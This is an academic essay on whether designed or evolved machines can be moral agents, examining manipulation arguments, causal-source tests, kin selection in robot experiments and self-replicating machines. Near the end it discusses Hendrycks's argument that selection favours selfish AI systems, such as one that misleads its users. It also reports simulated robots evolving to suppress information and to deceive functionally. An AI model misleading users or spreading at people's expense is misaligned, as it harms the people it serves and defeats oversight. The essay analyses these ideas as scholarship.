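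Pereboom's point about timing does not refute Fischer. Fischer can reply that Plum's responsibility depends on whether the neuroscientists displaced something that already belonged to him, however long ago they did it. Mele expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as responsible, because he sees no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how an ordinary zygote does in a deterministic world. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. They can still appeal to his devil example, but they cannot appeal to a general agreement that design removes responsibility.

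The usual reply to the Design Hypothesis in machine ethics is close to Semler's remark about genes and parents. It holds that any rule that excludes robots because outside influences shaped them will exclude people too. Gudmunsen calls this the claim that there is no relevant difference. He thinks Hakli and Mäkelä have not answered it, because the claim does not depend on incompatibilism. Frankfurt and Fischer, both compatibilists, think a designed agent's values can be its own. Defenders of the Design Hypothesis need a condition for responsibility that Bernie meets and Ernie does not.

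### The causal source of an action

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed such a condition in 2017, suggesting that an agent is fully responsible for an action only if the action's "causal source" is in the agent. An action usually has many causes, and its causal source is the one most strongly connected with it. De Marco and Cyr explain that the strength of a connection depends on two things.

The first is reliability, which is how well a change in the cause predicts what happens when the circumstances stay fixed. A champion darts player's decision to aim for the bullseye instead of the triple twenty is a good guide to where the dart will land, but a beginner's is not. The second is stability, which is how well the connection between cause and effect holds when the circumstances change. If no doctor is nearby, a shot in the leg and a shot in the heart may both kill. But a doctor's arrival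 could easily save the person shot in the leg, so the connection between that shot and death is less stable.

Deery and Nahmias think Diana's decision is more strongly connected with Ernie's action than his own decision is. Suppose that, just before he acts, Ernie receives a text message from his sister that makes him forget what he was about to do. Ernie could not have allowed for the message when he made his decision, because he did not know it was coming, but Diana would have foreseen it and built a different zygote so that he would still act as she intended. No one designed Bernie to perform his action, so his own decision is its causal source.

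An invented example shows what the test compares. When a customer pays too much, a robot at a shop till deliberates and decides whether to return the extra money or keep it. On 20 days out of 100, the cash drawer jams after the robot has decided, and the money stays inside unless something else releases it. The robot's designer wants it to return the money and has given it values that always lead to that decision. The designer has also installed a backup that carries out the designer's choice whenever the drawer jams.

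We measure the designer's influence by changing the designer's choice and letting everything else follow. The customer gets the money with probability 1 if the designer chooses "return" and 0 if the designer chooses "keep", a difference of 1. We measure the robot's influence by leaving the designer's choice at "return" and changing only the robot's decision. If the robot decides to return the money, the probability is again 1. If it decides to keep the money, the probability is 0.2, because the backup still returns it on the days when the drawer jams. The difference is 0.8, which is less than the designer's, so the designer is the causal source.

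Without the backup, the money is returned only if the robot decides to return it and the drawer works. Changing either the designer's choice or the robot's decision now changes the probability of return from 0.8 to 0, so they have equal influence. In a third version, there is no backup and the designer has less control over the robot's values. The robot decides to return the money with probability 0.6 if the designer wants that, and 0.4 if the designer wants the opposite. The designer's influence is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the robot's is still 0.8.

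| Robot | Difference made by the designer's choice | Difference made by the robot's decision | Causal source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values fixed, with backup | 1.0 | 0.8 | designer |
| Values fixed, no backup | 0.8 | 0.8 | tie |
| Values only influenced, no backup | 0.16 | 0.8 | robot |

These numbers combine reliability and stability, which Deery and Nahmias treat separately. If a designer can affect an action only through the robot's deliberation, the designer's influence on the action is the designer's influence on the deliberation multiplied by the deliberation's influence on the action. Neither number can be greater than 1, so the designer can at best tie with the robot. To have more influence than the robot, the designer needs another route to the result, such as a backup or Diana's foresight. According to Gudmunsen, Deery and Nahmias think that ties are rare and that in a tie the agent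 may share responsibility. If they are right, a robot whose designers fixed all its values but could not anticipate its circumstances might be partly responsible for what it did.

The two measures can also conflict. De Marco and Cyr report an example from Hannah Tierney and David Glick in which a mob boss orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's order has the more stable connection with the death, because the boss would find another way if circumstances changed. The hitman's decision has the more reliable connection, because it settles when and how the victim dies. Neither is stronger on both measures, so the test does not identify a source. Many designed machines would be like the hitman, because the designer sets a general aim and the machine works out the details. Gudmunsen thinks such technical problems can be solved but does not try to solve them.

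### Agentless Sources

Gudmunsen accepts the causal-source test but thinks that only other agents can take away someone's autonomy. Under his condition, Agentless Sources, an agent is not autonomous in performing an action, and cannot be responsible for it, if the causal source of that action is another agent's action. Tierney and Glick describe a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is still to blame. Gudmunsen's condition allows for this because a pothole is not an agent.

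Gudmunsen argues that the other agent need not have intended the result. The philosopher Robyn Repko Waller proposed that manipulation reduces responsibility when the manipulator effectively intends the victim's action. Gudmunsen replies with a variation on the zygote case in which Diana cares only about Ernie but foresees that implanting the zygote will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. Diana does not intend this, but Gudmunsen thinks she has still manipulated Mary.

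Dropping intention also helps with milder cases. De Marco and Cyr describe Carl, who has sworn off snacks. A manipulator gives him a resistible urge to eat one about once a day, and Carl gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Waller's view implies that Carl is less to blame than if the urge had arisen naturally, and it cannot treat Ernie very differently from Carl. The causal-source test clearly distinguishes them. Carl remains responsible because the urge rarely leads to a snack, while his decision nearly always determines whether he eats one.

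Gudmunsen has two replies to the claim that this condition would also excuse ordinary people. One is that other people are the causal source of only some of what we do. They may be the source of certain habits or tastes, but a person who lacks autonomy in these can still be responsible in general. Gudmunsen accepts that somebody whom a cult has indoctrinated from birth might not be responsible.

Gudmunsen's other reply is that evolution and chance shape people in ways their parents do not control. Parents decide to have a child, but they do not choose its genes, so their decision is not the causal source of what the child later does. Evolution has also given humans strong motives of their own, such as a taste for sugar and salt and a fear of danger. Anyone who wants to control a human has to overcome these motives as well as the person's own reasoning. He therefore thinks evolution protects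 people's autonomy, and that nearly all artificial agents lack this protection.

The reply about conception is convincing. The reply about evolved motives shows that humans are hard to control from outside, but not that they govern themselves. If a man's craving for sugar always defeats his better judgement, he is no more in charge of himself because the craving came from evolution. Gudmunsen can agree, because Agentless Sources is only one condition of autonomy and the man may fail another, such as responding properly to reasons. But then ordinary adults are autonomous mostly because they can now respond to reasons, and their evolutionary past only does not disqualify them.

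### Why Gudmunsen recommends evolution

If Agentless Sources is correct, the Design Hypothesis is false, because a designer could make an agent without being the causal source of what it does. But Gudmunsen thinks most designers are the causal source. If the designers had wanted a machine for a different purpose, the machine would act differently. If circumstances had been different, they would have changed the design so that it still served its purpose, as someone designing a golf ball for the moon would use a heavier material. He believes this is true of every existing artificial system.

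The golf-ball example depends on the designer knowing about the moon. Engineers can prepare a machine for conditions they foresee, but not for everything it will meet years later. When they do foresee the conditions, they have a second way to bring about the result, as the backup did in the till example. So how often designers are the causal source of a machine's actions depends on how well they can predict its circumstances, and Gudmunsen does not show that they can usually predict them well enough.

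Gudmunsen considers three ways a designer might avoid being the causal source. One, which Maciej Musiał has suggested, is to choose the agent's desires at random. Gudmunsen objects that a designer who writes the list of possible desires still has too much influence. If the desires themselves are generated at random, the designer's influence may be weak enough, but he doubts that the result would be a coherent agent.

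A designer could also set out to build an autonomous agent. Gudmunsen thinks this would fail because the designer would still have to choose the agent's parts. The designer is the reason an agent cannot fly or survive underwater, and Gudmunsen thinks every detail of its behaviour can be traced back to the design in the same way. This argument is weak because limits on what an agent can do do not cause what it does within them. The designer of the robot at the till chose not to give it wings, but adding wings would not affect whether it returns the money.

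That leaves evolution, which Gudmunsen considers the most promising option. Using an evolutionary method is not enough, because designers usually choose the goal, the available mutations and the environment, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate. He proposes simulated worlds that the designer sets up and must then leave alone. These worlds would have enough physical detail, roughly at the level of cells, for organisms to develop abilities that no programmer listed in advance. The environment would keep changing and offer many ways to survive, so that no strategy succeeded for long.

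Gudmunsen thinks that even choosing which world to run might undermine the organisms' autonomy, for example if a designer generated 10,000 environments and selected the ones most likely to produce brains. Choosing at random would be safer, in Gudmunsen's view. This makes the method hard to use for its intended purpose, because steering evolution towards moral agents increases the risk that the designer becomes the causal source of what they do, while steering it less gives the designer less reason to expect any moral agents at all.

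Evolution is therefore one way to meet Agentless Sources, not part of the condition. An agent meets the condition if no other agent's action is the causal source of what it does. The third robot at the till did not evolve, and its designer chose its parts, but it meets the condition because its own decisions make the greatest difference. Gudmunsen also accepts that random design would work in principle. To establish that evolution is necessary, he would have to show that every other method of building a capable agent leaves the designer in control, and he has not shown that.

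### Storms and lucky surgeons

In another version of Beth's story, Mele replaces the dean and brainwashers with an electrical field that happens to give Beth Ann's values when she passes through it. Gudmunsen calls her Bermuda Beth. Mele thinks she has lost her autonomy just as the original Beth did, but she meets Agentless Sources because no agent changed her. Gudmunsen accepts this result. He points out that much about us is due to chance, and that this does not excuse us. People born in Nazi Germany did not choose to be born there, but we still hold them responsible for what they did.

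That comparison does not settle much, because a person born in Nazi Germany has years in which to accept or reject what others teach, whereas Bermuda Beth's values changed all at once and she had no say in it. The result looks worse when the new values are evil. De Marco and Cyr describe Sally and Natalie, two gentle women who each wake up with the values of a killer and murder a neighbour. Psychologists implanted Sally's new values during the night, while an electromagnetic storm caused Natalie's. Most people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Natalie too, but Agentless Sources gives them no way to do so.

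De Marco and Cyr contrast two explanations of such cases. On manipulator-focused views, such as Gudmunsen's, Sally is not responsible because another agent interfered with her. On bypassing views, such as Fischer's, she is not responsible because she acquired her new values in a way that bypassed her ability to assess and control them. Bypassing views explain Natalie's case too, but they provide no excuse for Ernie, who had no such ability to bypass when Diana made him. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has argued that cases with natural causes actually favour manipulator-focused views. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that these cases give defenders of bypassing no reason to switch views.

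The choice between these explanations matters for robots. A new robot is like Ernie in that nobody has bypassed any ability it already had. If a bypassing view correctly explains why Beth and Sally are not responsible, their cases do not support the claim that designed agents cannot be responsible. The claim would then rest on the zygote case and similar cases, about which compatibilists disagree.

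De Marco and Cyr also describe a manipulator who succeeds by luck. A beginner in neurosurgery turns a gentle woman named Nelida into a killer, as he intended. Most of his next patients die, and the survivors end up with odd traits, such as an obsession with petting penguins. The operation on Nelida would also have failed if his aim or the circumstances had been slightly different, so his decision is only weakly connected to the murder she goes on to commit. Her own decision is strongly connected to it, because she plans the killing and shoots well. By the causal-source test, Nelida is responsible and Sally is not, although the same thing was done to both women and only the manipulators' skill differed.

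The same applies to robots. If two teams build identical robots, one by skill and the other by a lucky mistake, only the robot built by mistake might be a responsible agent. Gudmunsen could accept this, since he already allows that randomness preserves autonomy. But it is a strange result for a theory of when an agent's actions are its own.

A related problem concerns influences that are never used. In a well-known kind of example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist watches a man's brain and is ready to step in if he is about to make the wrong choice. The man makes the right choice without any intervention, and most people think he is responsible. The first two robots at the till have the same values, and on a day when the drawer works they deliberate in the same way and both return the money. One of them has a backup, but it does nothing. By the causal-source test, the designer is the source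 of one robot's action but only tied as the source of the other's. It is hard to see why an unused backup should affect whether the robot is responsible.

Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, later argued that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible. According to De Marco and Cyr, Deery and Nahmias also say that only a perfect predictor could manipulate someone effectively in a deterministic world. De Marco and Cyr think this requirement is too strict, because people often carry out long-term plans, including plans to control others, without perfect foresight. If Deery and Nahmias are right, the manipulation argument hardly applies to human engineers. It may apply to some of them on De Marco and Cyr's view, but then a defender of the argument has to say how much control by an engineer or a parent is too much.

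### Gudmunsen's later position

In later work, Gudmunsen argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. Gudmunsen had already rejected the Design Hypothesis in the thesis, but the later argument is broader. In the thesis, Gudmunsen defends one condition, Agentless Sources, and considers how a designer could meet it. In the later work, Gudmunsen surveys the main replies to cases like Ernie's and concludes that each allows for responsible designed agents, although some constrain the designer much more than others.

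Evolution is then a way to meet a constraint that only some theories impose. Someone who accepts Agentless Sources still has to keep the designer from being the causal source of the agent's actions. Someone who agrees with Fischer about Plum needs only to avoid interfering with values the agent already has. A follower of Frankfurt can design the agent directly, as long as it ends up with the right capacities.

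## The view that moral capacities have to evolve

An agent that no designer controls might still be unable to tell right from wrong. On any theory of responsibility, a moral agent must also be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Gudmunsen thinks evolution is the best-proven way to produce this ability, and a stronger view would be that it is the only way. Both claims are independent of Agentless Sources, which concerns who controls an agent's actions, regardless of how the agent acquired its abilities.

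### Natural selection and Hamilton's rule

A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. If birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones, but a moth's colour has nothing to do with its parents' colour, the species won't get darker over generations, however many pale moths the birds eat.

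These conditions do not require living cells, so a population of programs can meet them too. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe how this works with robots. A robot's "genome" is a string of numbers that sets the strength of the connections in its neural network, which turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. The first generation gets random numbers and behaves randomly. The experimenters then breed the robots that do best at a task, swapping parts between pairs of genomes and changing a few numbers at random. Floreano and Keller say Alan Turing first proposed something like this in the 1950s because he thought intelligent machines would be too difficult for a human to design.

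Robots can evolve useful habits that nobody thought of. In one experiment, researchers scored 80 robots on how efficiently they moved around a looping maze. In fewer than 100 generations, most of them had stopped hitting the walls. The best ones drove at about half their maximum speed and did not get any faster over another 100 generations. Their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so a faster robot would have detected walls too late.

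It is harder to see how selection could produce altruism. Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the actor's own reproduction and increases someone else's, whatever the motive. A gene for such acts should apparently die out. In 1964, William Hamilton showed that it can spread if

rb − c > 0,

where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. The costs and benefits are in numbers of offspring. Relatedness measures how much more likely the two are to share genes than random members of the population. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for first cousins and 0 for strangers.

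Suppose a bird raises one fewer chick so that its sister can raise three more. Then rb − c is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and selection favours helping. If the bird makes the same sacrifice for a cousin, the result is 0.125 × 3 − 1 = −0.625, and selection opposes it.

We can see why by counting copies of a rare gene for helping. Each of the helper's own chicks would inherit the gene with probability 1/2, so giving up one chick means half a copy fewer on average. Each of the sister's chicks has it with probability 1/4, so three extra chicks add three quarters of a copy on average, and the number of copies increases overall. A cousin's chick has it with probability only 1/16, so the cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for the number to increase. Biologists call this process kin selection.

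Researchers have rarely tested the rule in the wild, as Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*. They found that tits that help feed other birds' chicks are less likely to survive, so the help is altruistic in the biological sense. Measuring both the harm to the helper and the benefit to the recipients is usually much harder.

### Bees, chimpanzees and humans

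Gudmunsen's account of how humans came to respond to moral reasons starts with kin selection. Following the philosopher William FitzPatrick, he assumes that evolution can explain some of our moral capacities and tendencies. This does not mean that whatever evolves is right. A parent who abandons a child in hard times may leave more descendants, but that would not justify abandoning the child.

He compares animals on two scales. Range is how many types of moral reason an agent can respond to, and precision is how finely it distinguishes them. A ruler who considers the general interest of 50 million people responds to one vague reason. If the ruler could consider each person's interests separately, there would be 50 million precise reasons, all of much the same type. To meet Gudmunsen's human standard of adequacy, an agent has to match the average person on both scales.

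Bees have what Gudmunsen calls biological capacities. Most workers are sterile, and they bring food back for the hive and die defending it. Kin selection is the standard explanation for this behavior, although some biologists think it explains less about social insects than people often assume. Gudmunsen thinks a bee that sacrifices its own interests for the hive is responding to a moral reason, because most moral theories include a reason to help others at some cost to oneself. But the bee responds to very few moral reasons, and it cannot adapt to an unfamiliar situation.

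Humans have some biological capacities too. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce says that the importance of the mother-child bond is enough to show that kin selection mattered in our past. But human parents can decide not to act on the motives their hormones produce.

Joyce also thinks that kin selection may explain helping in both bees and chimpanzees, although the mechanisms inside the animals are very different. Chimpanzees live in groups with shifting alliances, where reputation matters, and they tend to help trusted allies more than those who sided with them only once. They have psychological capacities: they get angry at cheats and seem sympathetic to the injured. These emotions depend on who did what to whom, so a chimpanzee can respond to more kinds of moral reasons than a bee can, and more precisely.

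The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) that apes can represent what others want and intend, and that the ability to pursue joint aims was central to how human morality developed. An animal that can represent another's goal can help with that specific goal, not just behave in ways that usually benefit others.

Philip Kitcher discusses conflict between desires in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He describes a chimpanzee about to strip the leaves off a branch and eat them while an ally is nearby. The chimpanzee hesitates, then stiffly holds out a small bunch with its face turned away. Kitcher thinks it has both a selfish and an altruistic desire. Animals like this have the beginnings of "normative guidance", the ability to settle such conflicts in a principled way. But Kitcher also notes that a chimpanzee may restrain itself only because it fears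 punishment.

Finally, humans have conceptual capacities, which Joyce connects with language. Someone who believes that it is good to promote wellbeing, and that anything with interests can have wellbeing, can infer that we have duties to animals, which no chimpanzee could do. People can also follow a moral rule when they feel nothing, or rethink punishment as a way to reform an offender. They can also see why it is wrong to cut off a hospital's electricity to keep the lights on in a mansion.

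Nobody knows why only humans developed these capacities. Conceptual language has evolved only once, so there are no other cases to compare it with. The philosopher Kim Sterelny suggests that a more variable climate made cooperation more valuable. Joyce mentions the hypothesis that groups became so large that our ancestors needed language to maintain their relationships. Kitcher suggests that babies with bigger brains needed more care, which required more cooperation.

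The claim about bees is the weakest part of this account. The fact that a bee does what a moral reason would recommend does not show that the reason helps explain the bee's behaviour. Gudmunsen replies that even if he is wrong about this, biological capacities were still a step towards the later ones.

### Gudmunsen's plan for artificial life

Gudmunsen proposes that machines could go through the same stages in artificial life, a field in which researchers study simulated organisms that reproduce, mutate and compete. In the program Avida, for example, each organism is a list of instructions that it carries out in order, and copying the list sometimes adds or deletes an instruction. Avida organisms have evolved to perform a complex logical operation by combining simpler steps, even though some of those steps made them less competitive at first.

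In 2011, Jeff Clune and colleagues let Avida organisms evolve the ability to help others with similar genomes, to their own disadvantage. The organisms that helped their kin did better than those that helped everyone and those that helped nobody. Gudmunsen thinks this falls short of even the simplest animal morality, partly because the experimenters had put helping on the list of possible mutations.

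Gudmunsen expects something like a bee's dispositions to appear without much difficulty in the more open-ended worlds he recommends. He considers the objection that cooperation might be adaptive only in environments like Earth's. He replies that insects, fish, mammals and even some bacteria cooperate, and that game theory "proves that cooperative behaviour is adaptive in all worlds that share evolutionary forces."

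The psychological stage is harder because it requires mental representation. Designers could wait for representation to evolve or build it in from the start. Building it in would make success more likely, but the designers might choose the wrong things for the organisms to represent, and they would also have more influence over what the organisms do.

Floreano and Keller provide some evidence that simple representations can evolve. In another experiment, robots had a simulated battery that ran down after 50 steps and recharged only at a "nest" in one corner of a dark arena. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and returned to the nest with about 10 per cent of their charge left. Their networks had evolved to represent the robot's location, somewhat as cells in a rat's hippocampus do, and combined this with the battery level. Being able to locate a charger is still far from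 understanding what somebody else wants.

Gudmunsen admits that the conceptual stage is unlikely to succeed. A designer could recreate the conditions that might have led to human language, such as a changing climate, but other species lived through the same changes without developing language. He therefore suggests two other methods. One is to connect an evolved "artificial chimp" to a large language model, a program trained on human text. The model would put the chimp's reasoning into concepts and give the chimp new reasons. The other is to isolate the part of the chimp that responds to moral reasons, which he calls a moral module, and install it as a kind of conscience in a machine that already has language.

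Another problem is that the chimp would know only its simulated world. Someone would have to build a translator to describe real situations in that world's terms, and the way it described them could bias the result. The moral module might also be inseparable from the rest of the chimp's mind. Gudmunsen notes that a more complex world is more likely to produce such an organism but would also make the organism harder to take apart.

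Although he calls the plan speculative, he gives it a high chance of reaching the level of a chimpanzee and a lower but significant chance of producing adequate responsiveness to moral reasons. The evidence does not support that much confidence. Avida's organisms and the homing robots show that selection can produce some surprising abilities, but both fall far short of a chimpanzee.

### Robots that evolved to share food

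The first stage of the plan has the best evidence. Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested Hamilton's rule by simulating small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall (*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, 2011). Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in its neural network. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it. Keeping the reward gave the robot c, while sharing it gave the robot nothing and split b equally among the other seven robots in its group.

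The experimenters controlled relatedness (r) by cloning. A group of eight might contain three copies of one robot, three of a second and two of a third. If we pick two robots from this group at random, the chance that they are clones of each other is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7) = 14/56, so r is 0.25. A group of eight clones has an r of 1, and a group of robots picked at random has an r of 0.

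Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing will spread when r is greater than c/b, and this happened every time. With r at 0.75 and c/b at 0.25, for instance, the robots came to share most of their food, and with the two values reversed they kept most of it. When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping. Robots then shared about half of the items on average, as they had at the start, though populations drifted to very different levels of sharing. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects, whereas it usually assumes small ones.

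These results count against Gudmunsen's claim about game theory. When the robots in a group were unrelated, they shared almost nothing, even when the sharer lost only a hundredth of what the others gained. Another experiment, in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, paired robots that had no memory, again for 500 generations. Clones evolved to help each other in all 10 runs. Unrelated robots actively avoided helping, so they helped less often than they would have by chance.

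Cooperation can still evolve without kinship if it benefits everyone directly. Floreano and Keller describe groups of ten robots that had to push tokens too heavy for one robot. When the arena contained only heavy tokens, the robots came to push them jointly. When there were also light tokens, which a robot could push alone for its own benefit, unrelated robots pushed only the light ones. Groups of relatives kept pushing the heavy tokens at a cost to themselves, according to a later review, *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. So whether a simulated world produces altruists depends on which individuals interact and what they gain, and Gudmunsen cannot assume that every complex world will produce them.

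The robots that shared were altruists in the biologist's sense, but this does not mean that they acted for moral reasons. If the experimenters changed the rewards so that shared food did the other robots no good, a robot from a sharing population would go on sharing as before, because its sensors detect walls, food and nearby robots, not whether anyone benefits. Only later generations would stop, whereas a nurse who finds out that a medicine is harming a patient stops giving it the same day. The benefit to others explains why the population evolved to share, but no individual robot can respond to it.

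Waibel and colleagues conclude that kin selection does not require sophisticated cognitive abilities. This makes altruistic behaviour easier to evolve, but also makes it poor evidence of moral agency.

### Robots that evolved to hide information

Selection can also make robots less helpful. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source that looked the same from a distance. A robot gained a point for each moment it spent near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food. The robots could flash a blue light that the others could see. There were 100 groups, and the best 20 per cent of robots supplied the genomes for each new generation.

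In the first version, the robots flashed blue light at random half the time, and this behavior could not evolve. As they got better at finding the food and staying there, more light came from that part of the arena. Other robots evolved to head for the light, although none had evolved to signal.

In the second version, flashing could evolve. For about 16 generations the light became more informative, as before. But a robot that flashed near the food attracted competitors, who sometimes pushed it away, so robots evolved to flash less there. By the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5 per cent of them never flashed near the food. Some kept flashing because, once the light carried little information, other robots responded to it less and a robot lost less by flashing. About 11 per cent still flashed more than half the time when near the food.

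Hiding food is not quite deception, but *After 150 years of watching*, a review of methods for studying animal behaviour, reports that deceptive strategies emerged in a related experiment with communicating robots. The review calls the behaviour "functionally deceptive", meaning that it works as deception without requiring anything like a human liar's understanding. It would be as misleading to call the robots that hid food dishonest as to call those that shared it generous.

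### Selecting for agreement with humans

Wallach's earlier objection was that nobody can specify what the survival of the "most moral" would mean. A simulation can avoid this problem by letting agents evolve without scoring them. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes one such simulation, NoiseWorld, in which two agents reproduce when they come close to each other, and for every birth another agent dies at random. Genomes that reproduce more often therefore crowd out the rest, but this gives no reason to expect the survivors to be moral.

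The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean do specify a target, which they take from human judgement. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), they propose a machine that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral from data about how people typically behave. They want it to pick up patterns from cases instead of following rules, as a person acquires a virtue by practice. They develop the model further in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), using an example based on Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which does not have room for everyone who needs saving.

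In a simplified version of the method, each training case is a list of numbers that describes the situation, what a person did and what the person intended, together with the correct label. In one case, a captain turns away a swimmer because the boat is full. In another, the captain does the same because somebody else has paid for the place, and one of the numbers marks the bribe. The computer generates many different networks and tests them on cases like these. A network that gets 85 labels out of 100 right is more likely to pass on its structure and connections, with small changes, than one that gets 70. After many generations, the best network should also label new cases much as people would.

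This method uses selection, but the networks learn from examples that humans supply. This largely solves Wallach's problem, because the most moral network is the one that agrees best with the examples. However, the network also inherits any faults in the examples. If the people who supplied the data thought that captains should save their own countrymen first, selection would favor the network that learned this.

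The network also learns to classify other people's actions, which is not the same as acting on moral reasons itself. In their notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean say that the captain's intention is part of the input and does not correspond to anything inside the machine. The network could label the bribe "wrong" every time and still have no tendency to refuse one.

Their model would be easier to build than artificial chimps, but Gudmunsen would not accept it as a route to responsibility, because its designers still choose the goal.

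### Fitness and moral correctness

Hamilton's rule describes an unattractive morality. For a stranger, relatedness r is 0, so rb − c is negative however large the benefit b is, and kin selection would never favour giving up a finger to save a stranger's life. Selection can also favour withholding information, as it did among Mitri's robots. The usual reply is that people started with the same kind of partiality and partly overcame it. Someone can give to a charity for people they will never meet just because they find an argument convincing. An evolved machine with conceptual capacities might do the same, but it would then be using concepts to correct what selection had favoured.

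A biased or dishonest agent can still be a moral agent. We blame people for favouritism because they could have responded to better reasons. The objection shows that evolution may not produce good agents, but it doesn't show that evolution cannot produce moral agents.

Sharon Street raises a deeper problem in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone values. If evolution shaped our values independently of these truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that evolution favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is worse science than the simpler explanation that parents who valued their children's survival left more children, whether or not they were right to value it. She concludes that there are no such independent truths.

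If Street is right, a history of natural selection does not show that an agent's moral judgements are correct. But this applies to humans as much as to machines, so it cannot rule out evolved machines as moral agents without also ruling out humans. Some accounts of morality also avoid Street's dilemma. Kitcher, for example, thinks our ancestors invented ethics to deal with the conflicts that arose when altruism failed. On that view, a moral code can deal with those conflicts well or badly without having to match any independent truths.

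Dan Hendrycks is more worried about what selection would do to AI systems in practice. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that they will meet the three conditions for natural selection without anyone running an experiment. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep the ones that do best in commercial or military competition. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, by which he means systems that, whatever their motives, spread at the expense of others, including people. For example, a system that misled its users might spread further than an honest one.

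Kin selection would not help much, because two copies of the same program are as closely related as Waibel's clones, while a program and a human are not related at all. Relatedness does not have to be genetic. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots that learn from one another can come to help those they share information with, even though this leaves them somewhat worse off, and something similar might happen when language models pass on what they have learned.

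One reply to Hendrycks is that people decide which programs to copy and can choose the friendly ones, though he thinks competition will limit that choice. The robot experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. The same robots became altruistic or selfish depending on how the experimenters grouped and rewarded them, so selection does not always favour selfishness, but someone has to set up the conditions that prevent it. Designers could not do this under Gudmunsen's approach, because he wants them to leave their simulated worlds alone. His method may therefore be more likely to produce independent agents than friendly ones.

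### Other ways to produce the same capacities

The best argument that moral capacities have to evolve is similar to Turing's. Responding well to moral reasons is too complicated to program by hand, so some process has to find the solution without a designer who understands it. This is plausible, but natural selection is not the only such process. Engineers who train a network by ordinary machine learning often cannot say how the result works. In their notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean set aside several other learning methods that they call "equally promising".

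If training produced exactly the same network as simulated evolution, the trained network would be just as able to respond to moral reasons. Only an argument like Agentless Sources could then count against the trained network.

The history of our species does not show that evolution is necessary either. It provides one example of a process that produced adequate moral capacities, and Gudmunsen claims only that capacities like ours are sufficient. He even argues that a machine could respond adequately to moral reasons without evolving, by deferring to human judgement, although he denies that such a machine would be responsible. For the conceptual stage, which separates humans from chimpanzees, the two methods he considers more reliable both rely on a machine that learned language from human text.

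A defender of the requirement could reply that the people who wrote the text had evolved, so the machine's concepts still depend on natural selection. But in this sense everything humans make depends on natural selection, so the requirement would not exclude any machine we could build.

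## The view that moral agents must reproduce or sustain themselves

Natural selection requires a population that reproduces, so someone who thinks that moral agents must evolve may also think that they must reproduce. This could mean that a moral agent must be able to copy itself, that it must belong to a lineage that reproduces, or that it must maintain itself as living things do, by continually making and repairing its own parts. A mule has a long line of ancestors and maintains itself, but it almost never has offspring. A computer worm copies itself but doesn't repair itself. These requirements are easy to confuse because bacteria, cats and most young adults seem to meet all three.

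| | Can reproduce | Has ancestors that reproduced | Maintains itself | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mule | no | yes | yes | no |
| Copy of a computer worm | yes | yes | no | no |
| Infertile adult human | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Chance duplicate of a fertile adult | yes | no | yes | disputed |

### How a machine can copy itself

In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann explained what a machine would need to build another machine like itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, describes his three components. A building unit reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, a copying unit duplicates the description, and a control unit coordinates the other two. According to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, von Neumann took the idea for the building unit from Turing's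 universal computer, which can carry out any computation given the right instructions.

To reproduce, the machine needs a description of its own three units. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the control unit first starts the copying unit, which duplicates the description. The control unit then starts the building unit, which builds new building, copying and control units from parts in a stockroom and attaches the second copy of the description to them. The result is a complete machine that can reproduce in the same way.

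The machine therefore follows the description as instructions for building its offspring and also copies it as a string of symbols. Without its own copy of the description, the offspring could not reproduce, and copying the description alone would not produce a second machine.

Von Neumann solved this by limiting the description to the three units. The copying unit duplicates the description without interpreting it. If the description also covered itself, it would have to contain a second description, which would have to contain a third, and so on without end.

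Similarly, living cells read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their offspring. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) compares von Neumann's copying unit to the molecular machinery that copies DNA in bacteria.

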